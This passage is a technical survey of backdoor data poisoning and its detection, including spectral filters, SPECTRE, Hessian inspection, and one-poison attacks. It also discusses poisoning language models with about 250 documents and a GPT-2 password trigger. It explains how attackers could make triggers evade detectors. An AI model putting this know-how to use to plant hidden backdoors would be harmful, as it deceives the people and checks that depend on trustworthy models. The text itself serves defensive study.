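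An attacker cannot always make the test trigger stronger. For example, a sticker on a stop sign can only be so large. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* fixes the test trigger and lets the attacker choose the training strength α. The weight along v first grows with α and then shrinks, because a small weight is enough to fit the poisoned labels when the training trigger is very strong. Clean accuracy rises with α, so testing on clean data does not reveal the backdoor.

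With equal variances and a small poisoned share, the backdoor's effect is largest when the training strength satisfies εα² = 1, or is higher if there is a ridge penalty. The spike in the +1 class then has strength 2 or more and, by the formulas, exceeds the BBP threshold for every ratio of features to examples. So in this model, an attacker who maximizes the backdoor's effect always produces an outlier eigenvalue, and hiding requires a weaker backdoor.

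When the clean data has unequal variances, a trigger can be both damaging and hard to detect. Without a penalty, least squares in effect whitens the data, so the trigger affects the fit only through α²vᵀC⁻¹v, the squared length of the shift after whitening. The top-direction filter does not whiten the data. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* proves for the squared loss that the most damaging trigger lies along the direction of least variance. This is also the direction in which clean variance best hides the trigger from the filter.

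The deer class with two levels of clean variance, 1 and 10, shows how much this can matter. Suppose the attacker moves 250 images into it from a second class of the same kind with a trigger of length 8, and that both the trigger and the difference between the classes (again m = 1.3) lie in low-variance directions. By the same formulas, the trigger causes about 70% of examples to be misclassified, compared with 18% without any poison, so the backdoor works. The poison raises the variance along the shift from 1 to about 4.2, but the filter misses it because the variance would have to reach 12.8 to produce the largest eigenvalue. Whitening with the true clean covariance would expose the backdoor, because the whitened spike strength of 3.2 is well above the threshold of 0.88.

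The predictions about the attack also held for at least one deep network, in an experiment that did not test detection. A ResNet-18, a common image classifier, trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% poison showed the same rise in clean accuracy, the same peak in attack success and the same advantage for low-variance directions.

### Looking at the trained model instead of the data

Granziol and Flynn propose instead that the defender compute the Hessian of the trained model's loss with respect to the input, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves as the pixels change. A backdoored model is unusually sensitive to the trigger, so the top eigenvector of this matrix may resemble the trigger. The method needs no poisoned examples, so the defender can use it even on a model that someone else trained.

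For linear regression with squared loss, the Hessian is ββᵀ, and its top eigenvector is the weight vector. The weight vector's overlap with v has no threshold, but it can be tiny. At the MNIST ratio with 0.1% poison and θ = 1, the top eigenvector of the data covariance has an overlap of 0.97 with v, while the weight vector has an overlap of only 0.02. The attack still succeeds almost every time, because a long trigger needs only a small weight to change the prediction. With 10% poison exactly at the BBP threshold, the overlap is zero for the covariance and 0.34 for the weights. The two inspections fail under different conditions, so a defender who has both the data and the model could use both.

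On MNIST, Granziol and Flynn added a small cross to the corner of 10% of the images of digits other than 0 and relabeled those images 0. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 88.2% to 87.8%. Adding the cross changed the poisoned model's prediction on 79.8% of the test images that both it and the clean model had classified correctly. The cross was plainly visible in the top eigenvector of the input Hessian, and removing that component from the inputs stopped most of the attack with little harm to clean images.

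Detection worked less well in deep networks. As the poisoned share decreased on CIFAR-10, the outlier eigenvalue and its eigenvector's overlap with the trigger disappeared well before the attack stopped working. The same happened on ImageNet, with 1.2 million photographs, where the eigenvector also showed the trigger less precisely. A small experiment with the language model GPT-2 used a password to unlock harmful answers. When tokens were ranked by the size of their entries in the top eigenvector, the parts of the password rose from ranks between about 30,000 and 49,000 to ranks between 57 and 97. Other tokens still had far larger entries, so a defender who didn't know the password would probably have overlooked it.

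Success in the CIFAR-10 runs also depended heavily on training. With the same 0.1% poison, the attack succeeded 2% of the time at a learning rate of 0.01 and 77% of the time at 0.03. No calculation from the raw training data alone could have predicted this difference.

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, explains the gap between success and visibility with kernel regression, which predicts from the labels of similar training examples and serves as a model of very wide networks. Suppose k nearly identical poisoned examples lie at a distance r from the triggered input, and let ℓ be the distance over which the kernel treats inputs as similar. If the poison changes the prediction by an amount A, the curvature it adds at the triggered input is

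(r²/ℓ⁴)·A².

As r shrinks, the attack keeps its full effect and the curvature with respect to the input vanishes. Vanishing curvature does not by itself hide the poison from a covariance test, because a tight group of examples far from the clean ones is easy to see in the data.

His experiments point to a more direct problem for the top-direction filter. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, the last hidden layer moved triggered images towards the average representation of the attacker's class. Networks trained to near-zero error tend to pull inputs with the same label together in this way. If the triggered and clean images merged completely in that layer, Δ would be zero and the spike would disappear, but the backdoor would still work perfectly. This had clearly not happened in the networks of Tran and colleagues, since the filter found most of the poison in them. An earlier layer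 might keep the groups apart, but a defender cannot know in advance which one.

### One poisoned example

Some proofs that a backdoor works do not assume Gaussian data. The simplest kind bounds the model's error on the poison using its error on the whole poisoned training distribution. If a model is wrong on 1% of that distribution and the poison makes up 5% of it, the model is wrong on at most 20% of the poison, so the backdoor works at least 80% of the time. This holds however far the poison lies from the clean data, but the bound weakens quickly as the poison gets rarer. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that with a single poisoned example among n, the bound is the overall error multiplied by n.

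A single poisoned example can provably be enough to backdoor a linear classifier. The attacker needs to know the training method, the number of examples, a bound on the classifier's output and a radius R that contains all the inputs, but doesn't need to know any of the inputs. The attacker chooses a random direction and places one example far out along it with the desired label. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to every clean example, so the clean data can do little to offset the poisoned example's effect on the classifier. At test time, the attacker adds a multiple of the same vector to an input to trigger the backdoor. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) makes the related point that, in linear models with more parameters than the task needs, a random unit vector works as a trigger with high probability.

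The guarantee requires the poisoned example to be longer than nτR, where n is the number of examples, τ is the largest cosine between the random direction and any clean example, and R is the radius that contains all the clean examples. With 5,000 examples and 4,096 features, τ is about 0.074 if the guarantee is to hold with 99% probability, so the poisoned example must be about 370 times as long as R. A defender could find it by sorting the examples by length. Peinemann and colleagues report that far shorter examples achieved 100% success on real data sets, and state that they did not study whether a defender could detect them.

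The attack is stealthier when the attacker knows a direction in which the clean data do not vary at all. Then τ is zero, the necessary length no longer depends on n, and the poisoned linear model makes the same predictions as the clean one on all clean data. A single poisoned example adds so little variance that the top-direction filter would miss it in a large data set. Whitening would reveal it immediately, provided the defender had enough clean examples to know that clean data do not vary in that direction.

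### A fixed number of poisoned examples in a growing data set

With a fixed number k of poisoned examples, the shift needed for an outlier eigenvalue grows as the fourth root of n, so it doubles when there is sixteen times as much data. In regression on random labels with a weak spike, the trigger must also double in length to stay as effective, because the attack's success rate depends on kα²/√(dn), the same ratio that determines whether an eigenvalue separates. When there is a real difference between the classes, success depends on kα²/n, so the same sixteenfold increase in data requires a trigger four times as long.

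In large language models, more training data did not dilute the poison as the linear models predict. In October 2025 experiments at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly and colleagues needed about 250 poisoned documents at every model size, even though the model with 13 billion parameters saw more than 20 times as much training data as the one with 600 million. The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* describes the experiments as part of the largest study of data poisoning up to then.

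In Granziol's kernel regression model, where identical inputs have a similarity of 1, k clustered poisoned examples move the prediction at the trigger by about k/(nλ + k) of the distance to the attacker's label. Here n is the number of training examples and λ is the ridge penalty per example. The clean examples are too far from the trigger to matter. If the total penalty nλ stays at 25, 250 poisoned examples move the prediction 91% of the way, however many clean examples there are. If λ stays fixed instead and n grows twentyfold, nλ rises to 500 and the figure falls to 33%. This suggests that a flexible model can memorize a rare trigger as a separate case with little effect on its other predictions, whereas a linear model has to use one set of weights for all inputs.

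Detection still gets harder as the data grow. The 250 documents were 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, so if they were of average length, the whole set contained about 156 million documents. With one vector of 4,096 features per document and equal clean variances, an outlier eigenvalue would require a shift of 57σ, nearly the 64σ distance of a typical clean vector from the mean. The necessary shift would be 27σ for the same 250 documents in a twentieth of the data, compared with 4.4σ for 250 images in the deer class.

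These figures assume that the defender pools all the documents, since ordinary training text has no class labels. They also assume that Δ does not change with the size of the model. Souly and colleagues' result covers only whether the attack works, and Δ could well be larger in a bigger model or for documents full of gibberish, which would make the poison easier to detect. But the assumption of equal variances makes detection look much easier than it is. At 57σ the poison raises the variance along Δ by only half a percent, which the differences in variance between real features would easily hide. Doubling the variance along Δ would take a shift of 790σ.

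A defender would have a better chance with a smaller set of documents. If another clue, such as a common source, narrowed the search to 10,000 documents that included all 250 poisoned ones, the necessary shift under equal variances would drop to about 5σ.

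## Experiments on CIFAR-10 with the top singular direction

Tran and colleagues introduced the top-direction filter in 2018 and tested it on CIFAR-10. The experiments are now dated, since attackers have found ways around the filter and the networks were tiny by today's standards, but newer defences still use the filter as a component. In *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for federated learning, each client runs the filter on its own data to pick out suspicious examples. The 2018 paper contains enough figures to check how much variance the poison added.

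### The attacks and the algorithm

The experimenters chose eight pairs of source and target classes, four at random and four by hand, the latter including planes labeled "bird" and cars labeled "cat". The trigger was a single pixel, an X or an L, usually with a random position and colour. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to the 5,000 clean ones in the target class. The paper calls these amounts 5% and 10% poison, which correspond to an ε of 4.8% and 9.1%.

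The network was a small ResNet, an image classifier made of "residual units", each of which adds its output to its input. It had three groups of five units, and the representation of an image was the output of the second-to-last unit. The algorithm has seven steps:

1. Train the network on all the data, including the poison.
2. For each class, compute the representations of all the examples with that label.
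3. Subtract the class mean from each representation and stack the results as the rows of an n × d matrix M.
4. Find the top right singular vector v of M, the vector of length one that makes ‖Mv‖ largest. This is also the top eigenvector of the sample covariance matrix.
5. Give each example an outlier score, the square of its projection on v.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects.
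7. After doing this for every class, retrain the network from a new random starting point on the remaining data.

The factor of 1.5 allows for clean examples that score high. With 500 poisoned images, the filter removes 750 images from each class.

### How much poison was left

The next table summarizes the paper's full results for the ResNet and for VGG, an older type of image classifier. The last column gives the largest difference, in percentage points, between how often the retrained network and a network trained without poisoned data put triggered images in the attacker's class.

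| Network and number of poisoned images | Attacks | Attacks with no poison left | Most poison left | Success before filtering | Largest excess after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 250 | 18 | 9 | 57 | 74–99.8% | 1.5 |
| ResNet, 500 | 18 | 11 | 7 | 90–99.9% | 0.6 |
| VGG, 500 | 18 | 13 | 23 | 83–99.9% | 0.7 |

Across the 18 ResNet attacks with 250 poisoned images, the filter removed 97% of the poisoned images. In the worst case, 57 remained, while removing 375 images at random would have left about 232. The backdoor stopped working after retraining in every case. For two attacks with the target "cat", the retrained network still classified about 8% of the triggered images as cats, but so did a network trained on clean data.

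The filter missed the most poison in the attacks that worked least well. Twelve of the 18 ResNet attacks with 250 images succeeded at least 95% of the time, and the filter left at most one poisoned image in each. The other six succeeded less than 90% of the time, and the filter left between 1 and 57. VGG shows the same pattern. The pattern probably arises because a trigger that the network has learned well also moves the representation a long way. In the linear models of the attack, by contrast, a backdoor could work well and still produce no outlier eigenvalue.

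Run as written, the algorithm removes about 7,000 clean images, or 14% of the original training set, when 500 images are poisoned. The retrained ResNets still classified 92.4–93.0% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 92.7% for a network trained on clean data.

Tran and colleagues also tested whether natural variety within a class could hide the poison. They merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets". In eight runs with poisoned cars labeled as pets, no poisoned image survived the filter. In eight runs with poisoned pets labeled as cars, at most six did.

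This result is better than it might seem, because the difference between cats and dogs also adds variance. If their means differ by δ, it adds ‖δ‖²/4 to the clean variance, since each group makes up half the class. Poison with an ε of 4.8% adds only 0.045‖Δ‖². Other things being equal, the poisoned cars would have to lie at least 2.3 times as far from the pets as cats lie from dogs to add as much variance. However, the network was trained on the merged label, so training did not require it to separate cats from dogs.

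Other natural groups may be more troublesome. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) describes a related detector that divides each class into two clusters and looks for a suspicious one. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, ran a version of it on clean CIFAR-10 data. It flagged at least 3% of the images in two of five training runs and none in the other three. Tamang suspects that some runs produce natural subgroups that resemble poisoned data.

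### Checking the published singular values

In two of the attacks, planes with a grey pixel were labeled "bird" and cars with a brown pixel were labeled "cat". For these attacks, Tran and colleagues report how far the poison moved the class mean and how it changed the largest singular values. They did not use these figures to calculate how much variance the poison added, but the calculation is short.

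Let k be the number of poisoned images and s the distance by which they move the class mean. This distance is ε‖Δ‖, so ‖Δ‖ = s/ε. The square of a singular value of M is the sum of the squared projections in that direction, or about n times the variance. Along Δ, the poison adds

nε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² = (5,000 + k) · (5,000/k) · s²

to this sum. The first three rows below come from the published figures, and the last two are calculated from s.

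| | Planes as "bird" | Cars as "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of the class mean, s | 6.194 | 7.343 |
| Largest squared singular value, clean images only | 1.43 million | 1.03 million |
| Largest squared singular value with poison | 2.60 million | 3.55 million |
| Added along Δ if k = 500 | 2.11 million | 2.97 million |
| Added along Δ if k = 250 | 4.03 million | 5.66 million |

The largest squared singular value can't be smaller than the amount that the poison adds in one direction. In both attacks, that rules out any number of poisoned images below about 400, including 250. With 500 images, the poison accounts for a little over 80% of the largest squared singular value, and the scatter within the two groups can account for the rest. A count of 500 also agrees with the paper's remark that 250 images were too few to install these two backdoors reliably, while 500 were enough. In both attacks,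 the poison adds more along Δ than the clean images have in any direction, so the top singular vector should point largely towards the poison.

This check assumes that the published values are singular values of the centred matrix, as the paper's text says. A table caption instead calls them singular values of the covariance matrix. If the caption were right, 250 images would be possible. But with 500, the poisoned cars would need a variance of at least 4,600 in some direction, four and a half times the largest variance of the clean cats, which seems unlikely.

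The formula for the added variance holds for any two groups, so the check does not test the BBP threshold or any other result about random noise. But it suggests why planes were a hard case. If 250 planes had the same shift as the 500, they would add only 1.11 million along Δ. Scatter within the groups would bring the total to at most 1.60 million, barely above the 1.43 million of the widest clean direction. The attack that left 57 poisoned images also had the target "bird" and was probably the one with 250 planes. With 250 cars, the poison alone would add 1.55 million, well above the clean value of 1.03 million. With fewer poisoned images, a clean direction should have the largest variance more often, and Hayase and colleagues found that the filter fails between about 64 and 256 poisoned images in their pixel attack.

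### Why the filter needs learned features

The same filter failed when Tran and colleagues applied it directly to the pixels. It failed even when they turned off the random flips and shifts normally used in training, so that the trigger stayed in one place.

A rough calculation shows how weak the signal is. On a scale from 0 to 1, a coloured pixel changes three numbers by at most 1 each, so its squared shift is at most 3. With 500 poisoned images, this adds at most 0.25 to the variance. If the overall brightness of the photographs has a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance along the direction in which all 3,072 numbers rise together is about 31, more than a hundred times as large.

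Simpler statistics did not work on the learned representations either. The lengths of the representations overlapped too much between clean and poisoned examples, and so did their projections onto a random vector, because a random direction captures almost none of the shift between the two groups.

Learned features help because the network has to change its prediction when the trigger appears. In an image of a plane, the trigger pixel must outweigh plenty of evidence for a plane. The layers before the output can do this by turning a tiny difference in the input into a large one in the representation.

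Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyze this amplification in a model with a single learned feature:

f(x) = wᵀx + (β/2)(uᵀx)² + c.

The sign of f(x) is the predicted class. The first term is an ordinary linear classifier, and the second depends on the square of the input's projection onto a direction u. With two Gaussian classes and no poison, training sets β to zero. Poison makes β nonzero if u overlaps with the trigger. In high dimensions, a random, fixed u has almost no overlap with the trigger, so the model behaves like a linear one. If u lines up with the trigger, the effect of a weak attack grows with the fourth power of the trigger's strength rather than the square.

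The difference is large when poison is rare. If the poisoned share falls by a factor of 100, the linear model needs a trigger ten times as strong for the same success rate, while the model with the learned feature needs one only 3.2 times as strong. In one simulation with 1% poison, on Gaussian data with the means and covariance of handwritten digits, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the learned feature and 15% without it. Seddik and Seddik assume the ideal direction for u in this analysis. When they trained u by gradient descent, its overlap with the trigger reached 60–95% of the maximum.

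Their paper is about what an attack requires, but the same feature would also help a filter. Suppose that the trigger moves an image by five clean standard deviations along u, and that clean projections on u are centred on zero. The squared projection then rises by 25 on average, while its standard deviation among clean images is only 1.4, so squaring turns a shift of 5 standard deviations into one of almost 18.

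*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* reports that a backdoored network responds to features of the source class as well as to the trigger. For planes labeled "bird", the shift Δ therefore combines the effect of the pixel with the difference between planes and birds. Planes labeled "bird" without the pixel would be a useful control, but Tran and colleagues do not report one, so we can't tell how much of the shift, which is about 68 units long, comes from the pixel. If much of it comes from the planes themselves, the filter should do worse against poisoned images whose labels look right.

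### Advantages that a real defender would not have

The experimenters placed the poison themselves, so they could count exactly how many poisoned images remained after filtering and compare the retrained network with a clean one. The results are good evidence that removing the images eliminated these particular backdoors, but the setup also made filtering somewhat easier.

The defender in these experiments knew how many images the attacker had added, which a real defender would not. The filter worked on many of the later layers, but the paper reports the layer where it removed the most poison on average, and a real defender could not identify that layer without knowing which images were poisoned. For repeats of the attacks with other random choices, the paper reports similar results only when the backdoor succeeded about 90% of the time or more. This excludes the weaker backdoors, which the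 filter handled least well.

The attackers did not try to avoid the filter either. They chose most triggers at random and used the same one on every poisoned image. Tran and colleagues argued that spectral signatures are a barrier to designing undetectable attacks, but splitting the same amount of poison into two groups later got most of it past the filter. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review with its own tests of a fainter pixel on one of the same class pairs, notes that the 2018 triggers were easier to see and to detect. All the experiments used one dataset of small photographs.

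Larger amounts of poison can also make detection harder. Tamang tested the same outlier score on CIFAR-10 with much more poison, using a white square as the trigger. The poison made up 9%, 33% or 50% of the target class, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in each case. The AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, was 0.93, 0.81 and 0.55 respectively, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

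At the first two levels, these figures understate the filter's performance. Tamang replaced each score by its rank within its class and then pooled all ten classes, which put the highest-ranked images from the nine clean classes alongside the poisoned images. When poisoned and clean images are compared only within the target class, the same results correspond to about 0.97, 0.94 and 0.58.

The paper does not explain the failure at 50%, but squaring the projections would cause it. When half the class is poisoned, the overall mean lies midway between the clean and poisoned means, so the two groups have about the same squared projections, even if the top singular vector points exactly along Δ. The unsquared projections would probably still form two separate groups, but the defender could not tell from them alone which group was poisoned.

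## Experiments with robust whitening: SPECTRE

The top-direction filter can miss poison when the clean images vary more along some other direction. Hayase and colleagues published the SPECTRE detector in 2021 to catch such poison. It estimates the clean covariance using a method that the poison can hardly distort, whitens the features with this estimate, and then searches for directions with too much variance. Researchers now use SPECTRE mainly as a baseline for newer detectors, such as *PSBD* (2024) and *SCR* (2026).

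### The algorithm

The defender trains a network on all the data and collects the representations of one class, each with 4,096 numbers. SPECTRE then takes these steps:

1. Subtract the class mean, find the k directions of greatest variance, and keep only the coordinates along them.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance matrix of the clean examples in these k dimensions with the robust filters of Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues.
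3. Subtract the estimated mean and whiten all the examples with the estimated covariance.
4. Give each example a quantum entropy score, a weighted average of its squared projections on several directions.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the expected number of poisoned ones, and retrain.

The projection in step 1 is necessary because a class has only about 5,000 images. In 4,096 dimensions, the guarantee for the robust covariance estimate would require billions of examples. In 50 dimensions with 250 poisoned images, it still requires about a million, ignoring constants and logarithms, so no theorem ensures that step 2 works here. Fewer dimensions also lower the BBP threshold. With 125 poisoned images, a whitened shift must exceed 6.1 clean standard deviations in 4,096 dimensions, but only 2.0 in 50 dimensions if the projection preserves the shift.

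The projection may not preserve the shift, because step 1 ranks the directions before whitening. In the earlier example of a deer class with two variance levels, about 410 directions had high clean variance, and a low-variance direction carrying the poison ranked just below them. SPECTRE with k = 100 would discard that direction in step 1. It can work on real networks only if the poison lies mostly within the first k directions.

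Step 2 uses fourth moments because the defender does not yet know how much variance is normal, and so can't look for extra variance. The defender pairs up the examples, subtracts one member of each pair from the other, and rescales the differences to have variance 1 in every direction. For Gaussian data, the square of any coordinate then has variance 2. If 250 of 5,250 images have a shift of eight clean standard deviations, most differences along the shift are small and a few are very large, so the square of the coordinate in that direction has a variance of about 6.4. The filter finds the quadratic function of the coordinates whose variance most exceeds its Gaussian value, removes the most extreme differences, and repeats.

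### A score between vector length and the top direction

Let Σ̃ be the covariance matrix of all the whitened examples, including the poison, and let λ₁ be its largest eigenvalue. A whitened example h gets the score

τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(β(Σ̃ − I)/(λ₁ − 1)),

where exp is the matrix exponential, Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and β is a parameter that the defender chooses. Q has the same eigenvectors as Σ̃. A direction with variance λ gets a weight proportional to exp(β(λ − 1)/(λ₁ − 1)).

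If β is zero, all directions have the same weight and the score is the squared length of h divided by k. As β grows, the weight moves to the top direction, and the score approaches the squared projection that the top-direction filter uses. Hayase and colleagues set β to 4 in all their experiments, which gives the top direction 55 times the weight of a direction with variance 1. In 50 dimensions with one raised variance, the top direction gets 53% of the total weight. If two groups of poison raise the variance equally in two directions, each direction gets 35%, so splitting the poison no longer hides one of the groups.

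The name comes from quantum entropy, which is larger when weight is more spread out. Among all ways to distribute a total weight of 1 over the directions, Q/Tr(Q) maximizes the weighted variance plus a multiple of this entropy.

The next table shows how many poisoned images remained after robust whitening with different values of β.

| Attack | β = 0 (length) | β = 2 | β = 4 | β = 8 | β = ∞ (top direction) |
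|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, 500 images | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
| Two pixels, 250 images | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
| Three pixels, 62 images | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Filtering by the top direction left 118 poisoned images in the one-pixel attack, which is surprising because this attack had the strongest signal. Hayase and colleagues found that the top direction was 36° away from the shift Δ. Sampling noise cannot explain such a large angle. With k = 50 and equal scatter in both groups, the overlap formula would give 36° only if the shift were about 1.4 clean standard deviations, and filtering by vector length could not have found 497 of the 500 poisoned images with such a small shift. Hayase and colleagues attribute the angle to strong variation among the poisoned images in many directions, which pulled the top direction away from Δ.

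This is evidence against the assumption that clean and poisoned examples have the same scatter. It also conflicts with a requirement of Wang and colleagues' later guarantee for robust whitening, that the poison vary less than the clean data in every direction.

### Results for pixel triggers

The main experiments used images of trucks labeled "deer", with the ordinary pixel attack and its two-way and three-way versions. The percentages in the table are attack success rates on images with the full trigger, and the last two columns give the number of poisoned images each detector removed.

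| Pixels | Poisoned images | No defence | After filter | After SPECTRE | Removed by filter | Removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 94% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 471 | 500 |
| 1 | 250 | 89% | 88% | 0.1% | 103 | 249 |
| 1 | 125 | 63% | 83% | 0.0% | 0 | 122 |
| 2 | 500 | 99% | 91% | 0.0% | 172 | 495 |
| 2 | 250 | 89% | 82% | 0.2% | 9 | 237 |
| 2 | 125 | 11% | 14% | 0.0% | 0 | 118 |
| 3 | 500 | 99% | 97% | 0.0% | 147 | 486 |
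| 3 | 250 | 91% | 37% | 0.0% | 0 | 241 |
| 3 | 125 | 62% | 35% | 0.0% | 0 | 122 |

SPECTRE worked with about 64 to 256 poisoned images, a range in which the one-pixel attack succeeds but the filter fails. With 31 poisoned images, the attack succeeded only 8% of the time, and SPECTRE still removed 30 of them. With 15, SPECTRE found none, but the attack did not work either. The networks classified 92.5–93.5% of ordinary test images correctly throughout.

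In several of these attacks, the filter did worse than chance. With three pixels and 250 poisoned images, it removed 375 images, none of them poisoned. Removing 375 images at random would have caught about 18 poisoned ones. The poisoned images must therefore have been unusually close to the centre along the top direction, as in the counterexample of Wang and colleagues.

The success rates are less reliable than the counts, because each comes from a single training run. In the three-pixel attack, the filter removed none of the 250 poisoned images, yet the success rate fell from 91% to 37%. In the one-pixel attack with 125 poisoned images, it also removed none, and the success rate rose from 63% to 83%. Hayase and colleagues attribute this rise to the removal of clean images. But removing them raised the poisoned share only from 2.4% to 2.5%, so differences between training runs probably account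 for much of both changes.

The top-direction filter also did much worse here than in the original experiments. Hayase and colleagues tested nine other pairs of classes, each with 500 images poisoned with a one-pixel trigger, and the filter failed to remove between 9 and 305 of them. In the ResNet experiments of Tran and colleagues, also with 500 poisoned images, it never left more than seven. Hayase and colleagues reproduced the earlier setup and used one of the same pixels, but they do not explain the difference.

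### Periodic patterns and correctly labeled images

A periodic attack adds a faint wave pattern to the whole image. With 500 such images, the filter removed 19, again fewer than the 68 expected by chance, and the trigger still worked on the retrained network 98% of the time. SPECTRE removed 493, after which the trigger worked 0.4% of the time. The attacker can also use a horizontal wave on half the images and a vertical one on the rest. SPECTRE removed at least 248 of 250 images in both versions, while the filter removed at most ten.

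Label-consistent attacks use real deer images with the correct label. The attacker makes them hard to recognise, either with a small perturbation or by blending them with another class through a generative network, and puts a black-and-white patch in each corner. The network then tends to rely on the patches. SPECTRE removed every poisoned image in every attack that used at least 62. The filter removed all 250 poisoned images in both perturbation attacks, but only 47 of 250 in the blending attack. When there were 125 poisoned images, it removed at most 28.

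If much of the shift in the 2018 experiments came from the planes themselves and not from the pixel, correctly labeled poison should be harder to find. These results do not show this, since the filter found more of the poison in the perturbation attacks than the 103 of 250 trucks. But the corner patches are much larger than a single pixel, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the label.

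### Removing the whitening step

Hayase and colleagues also ran SPECTRE without whitening and with ordinary whitening, which uses the covariance of the poisoned data. The table gives the number of poisoned images removed.

| Attack | Poisoned images | No whitening | Ordinary whitening | Robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Three pixels | 250 | 0 | 119 | 245 |
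| One periodic pattern | 500 | 19 | 421 | 493 |
| Two periodic patterns | 500 | 457 | 407 | 493 |
| Blending, correct labels | 125 | 79 | 124 | 125 |

The first row fits the theory of whitening well. Without whitening, the poison stays hidden. After ordinary whitening, some of it can be detected, but only through its effect on the squared length.

To check whether the numbers agree, suppose k is 50, both groups are Gaussian with equal scatter, and the shift is six clean standard deviations. Removing the 188 longest vectors after ordinary whitening would then catch about 50 of the 125 poisoned images. After robust whitening, the quantum entropy score would catch nearly all of them. A single value of the shift thus accounts for both counts, 51 and 124. The check is only rough, because I chose the shift to fit and the experiment may have used a different k.

 

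With 500 images and two periodic patterns, ordinary whitening found fewer poisoned images than no whitening. Here the poison was strong enough to stand out in the original features, and whitening made it stand out less by dividing by the poison's own variance.

### Choosing the number of dimensions

No fixed number of dimensions k worked for every attack. SPECTRE needed a k of at least 85 when 31 poisoned images each carried one of two trigger pixels, because the poison was too weak to appear in the first few dimensions. For the blending attack with 500 deer images, k could be no higher than about 55, and SPECTRE could fail completely at k = 60.

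Hayase and colleagues attribute the failure at large k to heavy tails. Along the lower-ranked directions, clean images have more extreme values than a Gaussian distribution would. These extreme values also raise the fourth moments, so the robust filter removes clean images and underestimates the variance. Whitening then stretches those directions, and clean images can get the highest scores. The shortage of data may also contribute, because the number of quadratic functions available to the filter grows like k²/2 and exceeds the number of pairs of images above about 70 dimensions. The shortage cannot be decisive on its own, since the weak two-pixel attack required even more dimensions.

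The defender cannot count the poisoned images that each k would remove, so SPECTRE uses a substitute:

1. Run the detector for each candidate k and remove the suspicious images.
2. Compute the covariance of the images that remain, and whiten the whole class with it, including the removed images.
3. Choose the k with the highest mean quantum entropy score.

The mean score is a weighted average of the variances after this second whitening. If the poison is still among the remaining images, it inflates their covariance, and whitening hides it again. If the detector has removed the poison, the variance along the shift stands out. For 250 poisoned images shifted by eight standard deviations and k = 50, the mean score would be about 2.5, compared with about 1 if whitening hid the poison completely.

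| Choice of k | Average share of poison removed | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 76.5% | 0.0% |
| Always 100 | 86.8% | 4.0% |
| Highest mean score | 98.2% | 87.1% |
| Best k in hindsight | 98.6% | 90.3% |

The defender can use the same score to identify the attacker's target class, by choosing the class with the highest mean score over all values of k. This choice was correct for every attack that succeeded more than a third of the time. But the procedure always selects a class, even if none contains poison, and the defender must still guess the number of poisoned images.

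Wang and colleagues later fixed k at 32 and said the projection was mainly to save computation. Their detector compared averages over each client's examples. These averages should have lighter tails than single images, so the choice of k may matter less for their detector.

### Failures on other pairs of classes

In their abstract, Hayase and colleagues claim that SPECTRE removes backdoors completely whenever the benchmark attacks succeed. Their own appendix contains exceptions. For the nine other pairs of classes, SPECTRE removed at least 493 of 500 images with a single pixel and at least 118 of 125. With three pixels, the results were much more uneven:

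| Poison, three pixels | Images | Removed by SPECTRE | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planes as "truck" | 500 | 374 | 99.5% | 58% |
| Dogs as "cat" | 500 | 400 | 99.8% | 15% |
| Deer as "car" | 125 | 0 | 54% | 35% |
| Dogs as "cat" | 125 | 1 | 53% | 67% |

Some of the attack's remaining success with dogs is ordinary misclassification, since about 7% of dogs with the trigger were classified as cats even when SPECTRE had removed nearly all the one-pixel poison. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in the difficult cases the network merges clean and poisoned representations before the layer that the detector uses. Granziol later observed poisoned representations moving towards the target class in the last hidden layer. Whitening cannot restore a difference that the network has removed, because it can only enlarge one that remains.

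### Tests by other researchers

*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) largely confirmed the original results in an early comparison. SPECTRE reduced the success rate of a patch attack from 100% to 0.8%. For an attack that blends a faint pattern into the image, SPECTRE reduced the rate from 93.5% to 2.4%, while the top-direction filter reduced it to 7.3%. On data without poison, where anything SPECTRE flags is a false alarm, it lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 92.0%.

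*SCR*, from November 2026, reports weaker results for SPECTRE. On average, SPECTRE found 86% of the poison on CIFAR-10 and 66% on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes. The paper's new detector found over 99% on both.

The amount of poison may explain much of SPECTRE's weakness on Tiny ImageNet. If the stated rate of 1% refers to the whole training set, the attacker adds about 1,000 poisoned images to a class with only 500 clean ones. Robust statistics assumes that most examples are clean, so here it would treat the poison as normal and the clean images as outliers. The results for the blending attack fit this reading. SPECTRE flagged 50.8% of the poisoned images and 0.50% of the clean ones, or about 508 poisoned images and 495 clean ones, which is nearly all the clean images in the target class. For another attack, SSBA, the same calculation gives 676 poisoned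 and 327 clean images. This is about the same two-to-one ratio as in the class itself, so the detector did no better than choosing images from the class at random.

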